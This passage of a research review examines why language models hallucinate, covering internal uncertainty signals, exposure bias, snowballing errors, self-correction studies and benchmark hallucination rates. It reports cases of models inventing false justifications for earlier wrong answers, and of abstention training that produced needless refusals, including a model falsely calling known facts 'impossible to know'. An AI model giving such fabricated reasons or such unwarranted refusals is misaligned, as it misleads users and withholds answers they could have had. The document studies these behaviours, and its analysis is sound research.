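| Token probabilities | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Internal state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

The internal signal identified unanswerable questions almost perfectly, but it barely separated wrong answers from correct ones. On Gemma 2 2B, the average score was 0.90 for questions the model answered correctly, 0.86 for questions it answered wrongly, and −0.90 for unanswerable questions. A model that abstained whenever this signal was low would still make up answers to answerable questions, such as when a person was born.

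The near-perfect figure overstates how well the internal signal identifies unanswerable questions. A classifier using only the words in the questions reached 0.87, because the unanswerable questions were about different subjects from the answerable ones. Wagner therefore also used real questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption. On these, the internal signal's AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.78, compared with 0.59 for the wording alone.

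The Reddit questions are also a clear example of a model failing to use information it has internally. Under an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B explicitly disputed none of the false assumptions. When the prompt told it to point out false assumptions, it disputed 74% of them but also objected to 57% of the sound questions. Wagner then gave that instruction only when the internal signal suggested a problem, and the model disputed 42% of the false assumptions and objected to 14% of the sound questions. The instruction made the model more willing to object, and the internal signal helped direct its objections to questions with false assumptions.

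For forgotten facts, the relevant column of the table is the one for right and wrong answers. The internal signal was weak in the two smallest models, at 0.59 and 0.64, and much better in the three with 7 to 14 billion parameters, at 0.80 to 0.88. The samples were small, but the trend suggests that larger models may have a more useful internal signal. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that a signal of missing information transfers between question sets that lack information in the same way. It left unresolved whether different kinds of unanswerable question have distinct signals, which is a reason for caution about combining them.

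Most of this evidence comes from small and mid-sized open models, and larger models may act more in line with their internal signals. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) let GPT-4o choose whether to abstain, and links its choices to its internal confidence even after accounting for how hard the questions were.

### Connecting the signal to the answer

Training a model to use an existing internal signal to decide when to abstain should take far less data than teaching it what it knows. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) supports this. Fine-tuning on a set of factual questions made a model much less honest about the limits of its knowledge, but classifiers could still read those limits from its internal state. A little further training on honest answers restored this honesty.

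The same approach works poorly where the signal is weak. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* trained Llama 3 8B to refuse questions it had answered wrongly while keeping its correct answers. The model learned to refuse 82% of new questions of the same kind when the wrong answers had no strong association with the subject of the question, but only 33% when they came from a strong association, such as the one between Barack Obama and Chicago. Training on the first kind also made the model refuse almost 30% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

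Developers can estimate whether training a model to abstain will work before they start. They can collect questions that the model answers correctly and questions of the same type that it answers wrongly, then test how well a classifier separates the two using the model's internal state. If the classifier does well and the model still answers everything, the training is likely to help. If the classifier is close to chance, the training will probably produce needless refusals, and teaching the model the missing facts or letting it look them up would help more.

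## Exposure bias and errors that build on earlier errors

For most short replies, whether the model answers or abstains seems to be settled before the first word. A longer answer gives the model many more chances to make mistakes, and each mistake becomes part of the text from which the model generates the rest.

During pretraining, a model predicts each token from the human author's text, even when its previous predictions were wrong. When it writes an answer, it continues from its own earlier tokens, and this mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias.

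Suppose a model is writing a biography of Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, and gives her birthplace as "Paris". Human writers hardly ever make this mistake, so the model's training text contains few examples of how to continue after it. The training text does contain many passages about other people from Paris, and these often mention French parents and a school in Paris. The model may therefore give Curie French parents and a Paris school too, although it would have described her family correctly if it had written "Warsaw".

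### Captions and translations

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues described this problem in an older type of network in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). They warned that an early mistake can put a network in a state that never came up in training, where further mistakes quickly accumulate. Their remedy, scheduled sampling, randomly gives the network either the true previous token or its own guess for each training token, using its own guesses more often as training goes on.

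In image captioning, scheduled sampling raised the network's score from 28.8 to 30.6. The score measures overlap with human captions, not whether a caption is true. Using random words in place of the network's guesses gave 29.2, so a little of the gain may come from noise alone. A network that always trained on its own guesses scored only 11.2.

In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) linked exposure bias to hallucination. They trained German–English translation systems on medical text and tested them on other subjects, including law, film subtitles and the Koran. One system translated a line from the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines." Human judges found that 33 to 35% of translations on unfamiliar subjects were fluent but unrelated to the German, compared with 1 to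 2% on medical text.

They then trained the systems further with minimum risk training, in which a system produces several translations $\tilde{y}$ of each sentence $x$ and learns to lower their expected distance $\Delta$ from the human translation $y$:

$$\sum_{\tilde{y}} P(\tilde{y} \mid x)\,\Delta(\tilde{y}, y).$$

Because the systems now learned from their own output, exposure bias should have mattered less. The hallucination rate fell from 35% to 29% in one system and from 33% to 26% in another. Exposure bias therefore seems to explain some of these hallucinations, but about four fifths of them remained. The new training also scored whole sentences instead of single words, which may account for part of the improvement.

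The systems' probabilities suggest how a hallucination continues once it has begun. Before minimum risk training, a system gave the right translation higher probabilities than a random medical sentence only for the first few tokens. For later tokens, the probabilities were similar, so a system that had started on the wrong sentence could continue it with little loss of probability.

### A wrong first word and false reasons

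In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) looked for the same effect in chatbots. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. In the first set, they asked whether a number was prime. In the second, they asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. In the third, they listed 12 flights and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another.

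The models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and then gave reasons. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. When asked in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 answered no. The researchers call this a snowballed hallucination, meaning a false claim that supports an earlier mistake and that the model rejects when asked about it separately.

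| Question | Right answer | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false reasons rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false reasons rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime number | Always yes | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senator | Always no | 30.6% | 68.6% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Flights | Always no | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Average | | 60.1% | 67.4% | 83.4% | 87.0% |

The 68.6% for ChatGPT on senators may be a slip, since the paper's own count of 98 out of 153 gives 64.1%.

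When a model wrongly answers "No" to whether a large number is prime, exposure bias can't explain that first word, because the model has made no earlier mistake. Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to the limited computation a model can do before writing a single token, which is too little to test a large number for primality. Exposure bias affects the reasons the model gives next. Once "No" is in the text, a coherent continuation has to name a factor, and any factor it names will be wrong because the number is prime.

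The rejection rates may overstate how often models recognise their mistakes. A prime has no factors other than 1 and itself, so "No" was the right answer whenever the researchers asked about a proposed factor. A model that tends to say "No" to such questions would reject the factors even if it didn't recognise them as wrong.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering cut the average error rate to 9.4% for ChatGPT and 3.9% for GPT-4. Of GPT-4's 58 remaining errors, 55 included a false claim that the model could recognize as false when asked about it separately. Reasoning first therefore mostly prevented the initial mistake and did much less to stop one mistake from leading to others.

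Zhang and colleagues also suggested beam search, which keeps several possible continuations open. They couldn't test it on OpenAI's models, but the earlier translation experiments give reason to doubt that it would help. When Wang and Sennrich widened the search from 1 to 50 candidates, hallucinations rose from 27% to 39% in a system without minimum risk training. A wider search can keep a wrong translation despite its unlikely first words, and that translation can later score higher than the right one.

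A similar pattern appears in reasoning models. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) tested models on whether a network of points could be coloured so that no two connected points shared a colour. In one version of the task, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly declared 39 networks impossible to colour. In 33 of those cases, its answer would have been right if connections it had invented were real. The invented connections probably caused these wrong answers, whereas GPT-4 invented a factor to defend an answer it had already given.

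### The argument that long answers must fail

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has turned the worry about accumulating errors into a general case against models that write one token at a time. In the lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), $e$ is the probability that any token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

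$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

If $e = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this gives $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so only 37% of answers are entirely correct.

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |

LeCun concludes that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The table suggests a less drastic conclusion, because an error rate ten times lower allows answers ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that GPT-5 could look up and add 2,176 numbers in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. If its errors were independent and permanent, it made about one error per 10,000 steps.

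Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists the assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and a model can never recover from an error.

Exposure bias means that one error makes the next more likely, so errors are not independent. For a given average error rate, this leaves more answers free of errors than independence would. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of 100 tokens each and gets 1% of all tokens wrong, which makes 100 errors. If the errors are independent, about 37 answers contain none. If they all fall in ten answers, the other 90 contain none, but those ten average ten errors each.

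The error rate is also unlikely to be the same for every token. In "Kalai's birthday is 7 March", the model can easily get the first words right but may get the date wrong. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) estimate from earlier studies that only 5 to 10% of tokens are decisive in this sense. If 10 tokens in a 100-token answer each carry a 1% risk of error and the others carry none, about 90% of answers are correct, compared with about 37% if all 100 tokens carry that risk. They did not fit this model of errors to any data.

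To account for recovery, Miranda proposes treating a language model as moving between two states, on track and off track. If it has a 1% chance of leaving the track at each token and, once off, a 10% chance of returning at each token, it will be on track at token 100 about 91% of the time. This figure barely changes for longer answers. A reader may still have seen a false statement along the way, unless the model made and corrected it in hidden reasoning.

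### How far errors spread in biographies

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* that the share of true claims in GPT-4o's biographies fell from 94.5% when they asked for 100 words to 90.5% when they asked for 500. To test whether early errors caused the decline, they falsified the first sentence of each biography, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let GPT-4o continue.

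The false start lowered accuracy in the second sentence from 92.0% to 91.5%, but raised it slightly over everything after the first sentence, from 90.8% to 91.2%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model mainly runs out of facts it has learned well. In support, they found that 400 words on two parts of a person's life were 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than 400 words on one part. However, a birth date that is a year off constrains the rest of a biography only slightly, much less than calling a prime number composite constrains the next sentence.

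Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a stronger link between neighbouring claims in Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the factor was 1.71. Chakrabarti concludes that errors snowball faster in larger models, but the larger model was still more reliable in both situations. After a supported claim, the next was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one. The factors imply that these rates rose to about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim.

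Two neighbouring claims can also both be false because they concern an obscure part of someone's life. To test for causation, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to adjust the probabilities of the next tokens after an unsupported claim. This prevented 21 to 60% of the unsupported claims that would have followed. The adjustment kept the average disagreement between the two models constant, but it still used the stronger model's rating of each token, so some of that model's knowledge may have influenced the results.

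In the same experiments, Chakrabarti measured how much sampled answers differed in meaning, a common sign of uncertainty. This variation was 28 to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim. A model can therefore be less uncertain about later falsehoods than about the guess that led to them, which would make the later ones harder to detect.

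### Recovering from a mistake

Models do sometimes recover from errors, at least in mathematics. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the reasoning of several versions of DeepSeek-R1. On school mathematics problems, the models reached the right final answer without correcting the error in the text in 55 to 78% of cases, and explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6%. But in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), planted errors meaningfully reduced the accuracy of every model tested except R1.

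In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models fail to correct themselves because they lack the ability or because they don't use it. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply and compared how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in that rate when the error is in the model's own reply. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%.

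These were planted errors, many of them trivial, such as 1 + 1 = 3. When Tsui presented errors that models had made as the user's, the models caught only 4 to 11% of them. This is far below the 67% and 87% that ChatGPT and GPT-4 rejected in the snowballing study. One likely reason is that the earlier study asked directly about a single claim, which pointed the model to the possible error.

Language models can fail to recover from a mistake even after it has been found. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested four open models on step-by-step reasoning. Inserting an expression of uncertainty into a model's text steered it away from a wrong path, but the models rarely did this unaided. Even when they had the error's location, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

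Recovering from factual errors should be even harder. A model that makes an arithmetic mistake can redo the calculation another way, but if it gives a wrong date for a birthday it never learned, it can only withdraw the date, because it has no way to work out the right one.

### Single dates and whole answers

Exposure bias is a poor explanation for DeepSeek-V3's answer "03-07" to the question about Adam Kalai's birthday. The reply contained no earlier mistake to build on, or opening such as "His birthday is" that would have committed the model to giving a date.

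OpenAI objects more generally to blaming hallucinations on word-by-word generation, in which a model can produce an opening like "Adam Kalai was born on" that it can't complete truthfully. Any probability distribution over whole texts can be rewritten as a series of next-word probabilities without changing it, so a model that chose its whole answer at once would invent the same birthdays if it fitted the same training text. People also speak one word at a time, and nobody thinks this is why they make mistakes.

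The snowballing results concern computation, which OpenAI explicitly leaves out of its argument. A model that has to say "Yes" or "No" before it can test whether a number is prime does worse because of the order in which it writes. The same model usually gets the answer right if it works through the problem first. The two accounts therefore cover different errors. Missing facts explain an invented birthday, while writing in sequence helps explain the false factor that follows a wrong "No". Both can contribute to errors in a long biography, though the GPT-4o experiment suggests that missing facts contribute more.

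### Practice on the model's own output

Reinforcement learning scores a model's own answers, so the model practices continuing from its own mistakes. Researchers proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy for exposure bias as early as 2015. If exposure bias matters, models trained this way should be less likely to build on their earlier errors.

In an adding task designed by Sinha and colleagues, a model looked up a number each turn and added it to a running total. The researchers replaced some or all of its earlier totals with wrong ones and checked whether it still did the hundredth step correctly, starting from whatever total it had. Ordinary models, including very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3, did worse as the share of errors in their history rose. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, trained with reinforcement learning, were unaffected even when every earlier total was wrong.

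The training may not be the only reason the thinking models were less affected by their earlier errors. They worked out each step without referring to their earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns also protected ordinary models from the effect of past errors, with no extra training.

Models that resist their earlier errors have not reliably made fewer factual errors. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models more time to think about factual questions. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for the open model gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer when it thought less. Two models made fewer errors with more thinking, mostly because they abstained more. The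 experiment varied thinking time, not training, so it can't show how reinforcement learning affected these models.

Some of the reasoning looked like snowballing. In one case gpt-oss-20b began with "maybe in 2005", added invented support for the date, and ended with "I am fairly sure it's 2005". Zhao and colleagues also cite as evidence that wrong answers first appeared 17% of the way through the model's reasoning at high effort, compared with 46% at low effort. But the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long. If that holds for these questions, the wrong answer appeared after about three times as many tokens at high effort, so the percentages don't show that the model settled on it sooner.

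Training a model on its own output seems to help it continue after a mistake, but doesn't teach it missing facts or give it a reason to abstain. In the earlier experiments with right-wrong rewards, models also trained on their own answers, and they stopped saying "I don't know" altogether.

### Teaching models to take back a claim

Ordinary fine-tuning data contains almost no examples of someone correcting a mistake. In five widely used collections, Tsui found that the typical example had none of the words that often mark a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example had 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%.

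That improvement concerns planted errors and may not carry over to errors the model makes itself. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that training on artificial mistakes did not teach models to correct themselves, even when those mistakes covered a wide range of plausible ones. This is another case of exposure bias, because the model trains on errors that differ from the ones it will make. Developers would do better to collect a model's own false claims and train it to withdraw them, or to use reinforcement learning that scores the corrected answer.

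The scoring still has to favour honesty, because a model graded only on whether its answers are right or wrong has no reason to replace an invented birthday with "I'm not sure". For biographies, developers could also reward a model for stopping when it runs out of facts it knows well, even if the user asked for 500 words.

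## Models with similar knowledge and different rates of guessing

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial chatbot with different rewards, but they can compare chatbots already released. If two models have learned about the same number of facts and one guesses far more often, a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. Social scientists call this a natural experiment, because no one arranged the comparison or controlled what else differs between the models.

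### o4-mini and GPT-5-mini

Two small reasoning models from OpenAI, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, are a good pair to compare. OpenAI published SimpleQA results for both in its GPT-5 system card, the technical report that accompanied the release. Kalai and colleagues later reran the test, first with the plain questions and then with an open rubric that included an instruction to guess.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
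|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, plain questions | GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| OpenAI, plain questions | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Kalai and colleagues, plain questions | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Kalai and colleagues, plain questions | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Kalai and colleagues, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Kalai and colleagues, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

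On plain questions, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini both times but made roughly three to four times as many errors. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate by 1.6 points, a small but statistically significant difference. So o4-mini's lead on plain questions came from guessing more often, and it probably had no more knowledge than GPT-5-mini.

The figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. The instruction made it answer another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points, so about 9% of the extra answers were right. When it could abstain, 43% of its answers were right. It must have had some usable signal of which questions it was likely to get wrong. These results don't show whether o4-mini lacks such a signal or has one and doesn't use it.

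One added instruction raised GPT-5-mini's error rate from 21% to 77%. This comparison is even more informative than the one with o4-mini, because the model's training and knowledge stayed the same. Missing facts limited how many questions it could get right, but they didn't determine how many falsehoods it stated.

### What an 86% hallucination rate means

Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, has run a broader test called AA-Omniscience since November 2025. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Models answer in their own words, without tools such as web search.

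Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

$$H = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

The rate $H$ is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. If $A$ is the accuracy, the model answers a share $H(1-A)$ of all questions wrongly.

A spring 2026 article, Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% on this test. The hallucination rate covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly. Out of every 100 questions, it got 57 right, gave wrong answers to about 37, and declined or only partly answered the other 6.

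GPT-5.5 gives about 0.65 false answers for every correct one, a ratio of 37 to 57. The article's figure of 1.51 is wrong because it comes from dividing 86 by 57, two percentages with different bases.

The article also gives accuracies of about 57% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, but these seem to be their scores on a different measure, Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis put Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy at 55%. Claude Opus 4.7's hallucination rate of 36% was much lower than GPT-5.5's, but Claude Opus 4.7 may also have known less, since it wasn't among the three most accurate entries that Artificial Analysis listed in April.

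The hallucination rate can be misleading when models differ in accuracy. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines 30. Its rate is 50% (30 of the 60 it didn't get right). If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it still gets 30 wrong, but its rate rises to 75% (30 of 40). The model has become more useful without stating any more falsehoods. The rate is therefore most informative for comparing models with similar accuracy.

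### Equal accuracy with very different errors

The table below combines the spring figures with newer ones from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and from the results page for version 1.1. The news site Aigazine reported the approximate figures for GPT-5.4. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and the hallucination rate, with some rounding. For the two Claude models, either the accuracy or the hallucination rate is itself calculated from the published net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

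| Model | Test version | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 50% | 89% | 45% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55% | 50% | 23% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 63% | 51% | 19% | 18% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 50% | 15% | 8% | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 69% | 22% | 10% |
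| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.1 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 58% | 11% | 5% | 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | 48% | 4% | 2% | 50% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 4 Argon both got about half the questions right on version 1, but GPT-5.4 gave about six times as many wrong answers. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also had similar accuracy, but GPT-5.5 made 37 errors per hundred questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro made 23.

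Equal accuracy doesn't necessarily mean equal knowledge, because a model that declines many questions would get some of them right if it guessed. Argon probably had more knowledge than GPT-5.4, just as GPT-5-mini's accuracy on plain questions understated its knowledge. The same problem affects the comparison between Argon and GPT-6 Astra, which was 13 points more accurate. Argon would have had to guess correctly on nearly a third of the questions it didn't fully answer to close that gap. GPT-5-mini got about 9% of its extra guesses right, although Claude Opus 4.5 did considerably better when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess. The 13-point gap may therefore reflect both Argon's caution and gaps in its knowledge.

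Argon and GPT-6 Astra had almost the same net score, 42 and 43, so a user for whom an error does as much harm as a right answer does good would have little reason to prefer either. If an error does three times as much harm, Argon scores about 28 and GPT-6 Astra about 6. If errors do no harm, GPT-6 Astra is clearly better.

Argon's results on version 1.1 also bear on whether models can detect the limits of their knowledge. It got about 48% of the questions right and 2% wrong, so about 96% of its full answers were correct. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model had to give up 52% of its correct answers to reduce its errors to 5%. To have given up that many, Argon would have had to know the answer to every question in the test, but no model on the results page had an accuracy above 68%. If Argon could have reached 68% by guessing, it gave up about 29% of its correct answers. Its signal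 of what it knows must therefore be considerably better than the simulated model's, at least for short factual questions.

### Rates from 2025 to late 2026

The developers' rankings have changed quickly. When the test began, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Claude models led because of their low hallucination rates, while OpenAI and xAI did well mainly because of their models' accuracy. xAI's Grok 4 was the most accurate model. By April 2026, xAI's later Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, at 17%. In early November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the two lowest rates.

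OpenAI's rate fell from 86% for GPT-5.5 to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Wrong answers fell from 37% to 19% of all questions. About 6 of those 18 points came from more right answers, and 12 came from more questions that the model declined or only partly answered. OpenAI therefore reduced errors mostly by making the model guess less.

The fall has not continued. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50% on the same version of the test. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra, so its accuracy must have been at least that of Claude Opus 5.5, about 65%. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore gave wrong answers to at most about 21% of the questions.

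The rates for Anthropic's models have risen. *Bigger models are not the way*, a June 2026 blog post on arrowtsx.dev, cites 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 48% for Claude Fable 5, and the later models in the table are at 50% and 69%. Part of this rise may come from higher accuracy, which leaves fewer and harder questions in the formula's denominator.

Comparisons between the two versions of the test are only approximate. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and revised those that were ambiguous or had errors. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, but Argon's fell from 15% to 4%. Faulty questions in the earlier version could explain the difference, since a wrong answer key causes correct answers to be counted as errors, and the effect is most visible in a model that makes few errors of its own.

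Developers' own figures are even harder to compare. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first listed the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then as 2% a few hours later. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said that it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of the available models' performance. In Artificial Analysis's test, GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% and answered 19% of all questions wrongly. Both figures are higher than OpenAI's 2%, but a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked and what the denominator was.

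### What the differences suggest about causes

These results are evidence that pretraining doesn't fully explain why chatbots guess. All of these models went through pretraining, and none answered every question correctly. If pretraining determined how often a model guesses, models with similar accuracy should have similar error rates, and they don't. The difference most likely comes from what developers do after pretraining, including which rewards they use and which version of a model they release. The results don't contradict the birthday theorem, which applies to models whose probabilities still match their training text.

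Greater knowledge may also make it harder for a model to judge when to abstain. OpenAI's example is a question in Māori, where a small model with no knowledge of the language can simply abstain, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate its confidence. The version 1.1 figures fit this explanation, since the hallucination rate rises with accuracy across all four models in the table. But guessing also raises accuracy, which would produce the same pattern. The version 1 figures don't fit it, because GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than GPT-5.5 and had a much lower hallucination rate.

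The June blog post attributes hallucination to model size instead. It compares DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and a hallucination rate of 94%, with GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters and a rate of 28%. The two models come from different developers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

Developers now have some incentive to reduce guessing. Artificial Analysis ranks models with its Intelligence Index, which gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, with a lower rate scoring higher. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, and declines 25. Guessing on one of the declined questions would raise its index score by about 0.05 points if the guess is right and lower it by 0.10 points if it is wrong. The guess therefore raises the expected score only if it is more than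 about 67% likely to be right, whereas under right-wrong grading any chance of being right is enough.

This is close to what Kalai and colleagues want from a leading scoreboard, although the questions don't include the scoring rule. Artificial Analysis attributes Argon's gains on the index partly to fewer hallucinations, so caution helped Google's ranking. That doesn't prove Google trained the model with the ranking in mind. OpenAI faced the same scoring, yet released GPT-6.2 Astra with a higher hallucination rate than GPT-6 Astra.

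### Other differences between the models

GPT-5-mini and o4-mini may differ in their pretraining data, example answers, rewards or all three, and there isn't enough detail about their training to tell which. The comparison can trace the cause to OpenAI's decisions, but only experiments that change one part of training at a time can show which decision mattered.

Reasoning effort also varies. Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6.2 Astra at its "max" setting and the Gemini 4 models at "high", the highest that Argon offers. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model used 275 million output tokens on the full index, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models. More thinking can increase guessing. Zhao and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5's share of wrong SimpleQA answers by 9 percentage points. An effect of that size could explain much of the gap between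 GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Argon. Argon also used more than twice as many output tokens per index task as GPT-6 Astra but guessed less.

AA-Omniscience measures recall without search tools. A chatbot that looks up obscure facts will make fewer of these errors, so the benchmark's rates are a poor estimate of how often users receive false answers. They are more useful for predicting what a model does when a search finds nothing.

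Finally, a developer could lower a model's rate of guessing on AA-Omniscience by training it specifically for tests of that kind. Memorised questions don't seem to be the explanation, because net scores on public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models, with an average difference of 0.2 points. But a model with a low rate may have learned to decline short, obscure questions in general and still invent details in a long biography or a legal brief, where the same gap in its knowledge is less obvious.

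## Experiments that train models to admit uncertainty

If a released chatbot rarely guesses, that doesn't show which part of its training is responsible. Researchers can learn more by changing one model's training and counting its right answers, wrong answers and abstentions before and after.

These experiments aim to train a model that answers when it is likely to be right and otherwise abstains or hedges. If the model also states a confidence level, that level should match its accuracy. The model doesn't need more knowledge to do this. One that knows 40 out of 100 birthdays meets the goal if it gives those 40 and declines the rest, while one that knows 90 fails if it invents the other ten.

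If training has taught a model to tell what it knows, the share of its attempted answers that are right should rise. A drop in wrong answers alone doesn't prove that the training worked, because a model that refuses half of all questions at random will also make half as many errors. It will lose half of its right answers too, so that share will stay the same.

### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a base model every question in a training set and compared its answers with the correct ones. In their main version, they fine-tuned the model on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where it had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. A second version replaced the correct answer with a phrase such as "The answer is unknown" where the model had been wrong.

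The table shows the second version for LLaMA-7B. ParaRel contains short factual questions. The fourth column is the product of the second and third.

| Test questions | Answered | Right when it answered | Right, out of all questions | Original model: right, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, subjects seen in training | 44% | 86% | 38% | 38% |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 28% | 70% | 20% | 34% |
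| MMLU, subjects seen in training | 10% | 46% | 4% | 27% |
| MMLU, new subjects | 13% | 56% | 7% | 31% |

On familiar ParaRel subjects, the model gave as many right answers as before and very few wrong ones. On new subjects, it gave two fifths fewer right answers than before. The losses on MMLU look worse but are harder to interpret, because guessing at random among four options is right 25% of the time. Most of the right answers the model lost there may have been lucky guesses.

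Zhang and colleagues also checked how the original model did on the questions that the trained model chose to answer. For new ParaRel subjects, the original model was right on 63% of these questions and 34% of all the questions, so it must have been right on about 23% of those that the trained model refused. The refusals therefore matched what the model knew to a considerable extent, but nearly a quarter of them were unnecessary. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses a similar check, instructing models to answer the questions they have just refused.

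Some of the refusals were false. For example, the model was asked where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, and its answer was that this was "impossible to know". He died in Paris. Zhang and colleagues had taken their refusal phrases from a study of unanswerable questions, so the model learned to present gaps in its own knowledge as things nobody knows.

The trained models also refused 87 to 99% of questions with no valid answer, such as one about the lifespan of an invented animal called the Leogoteo. However, these tests contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

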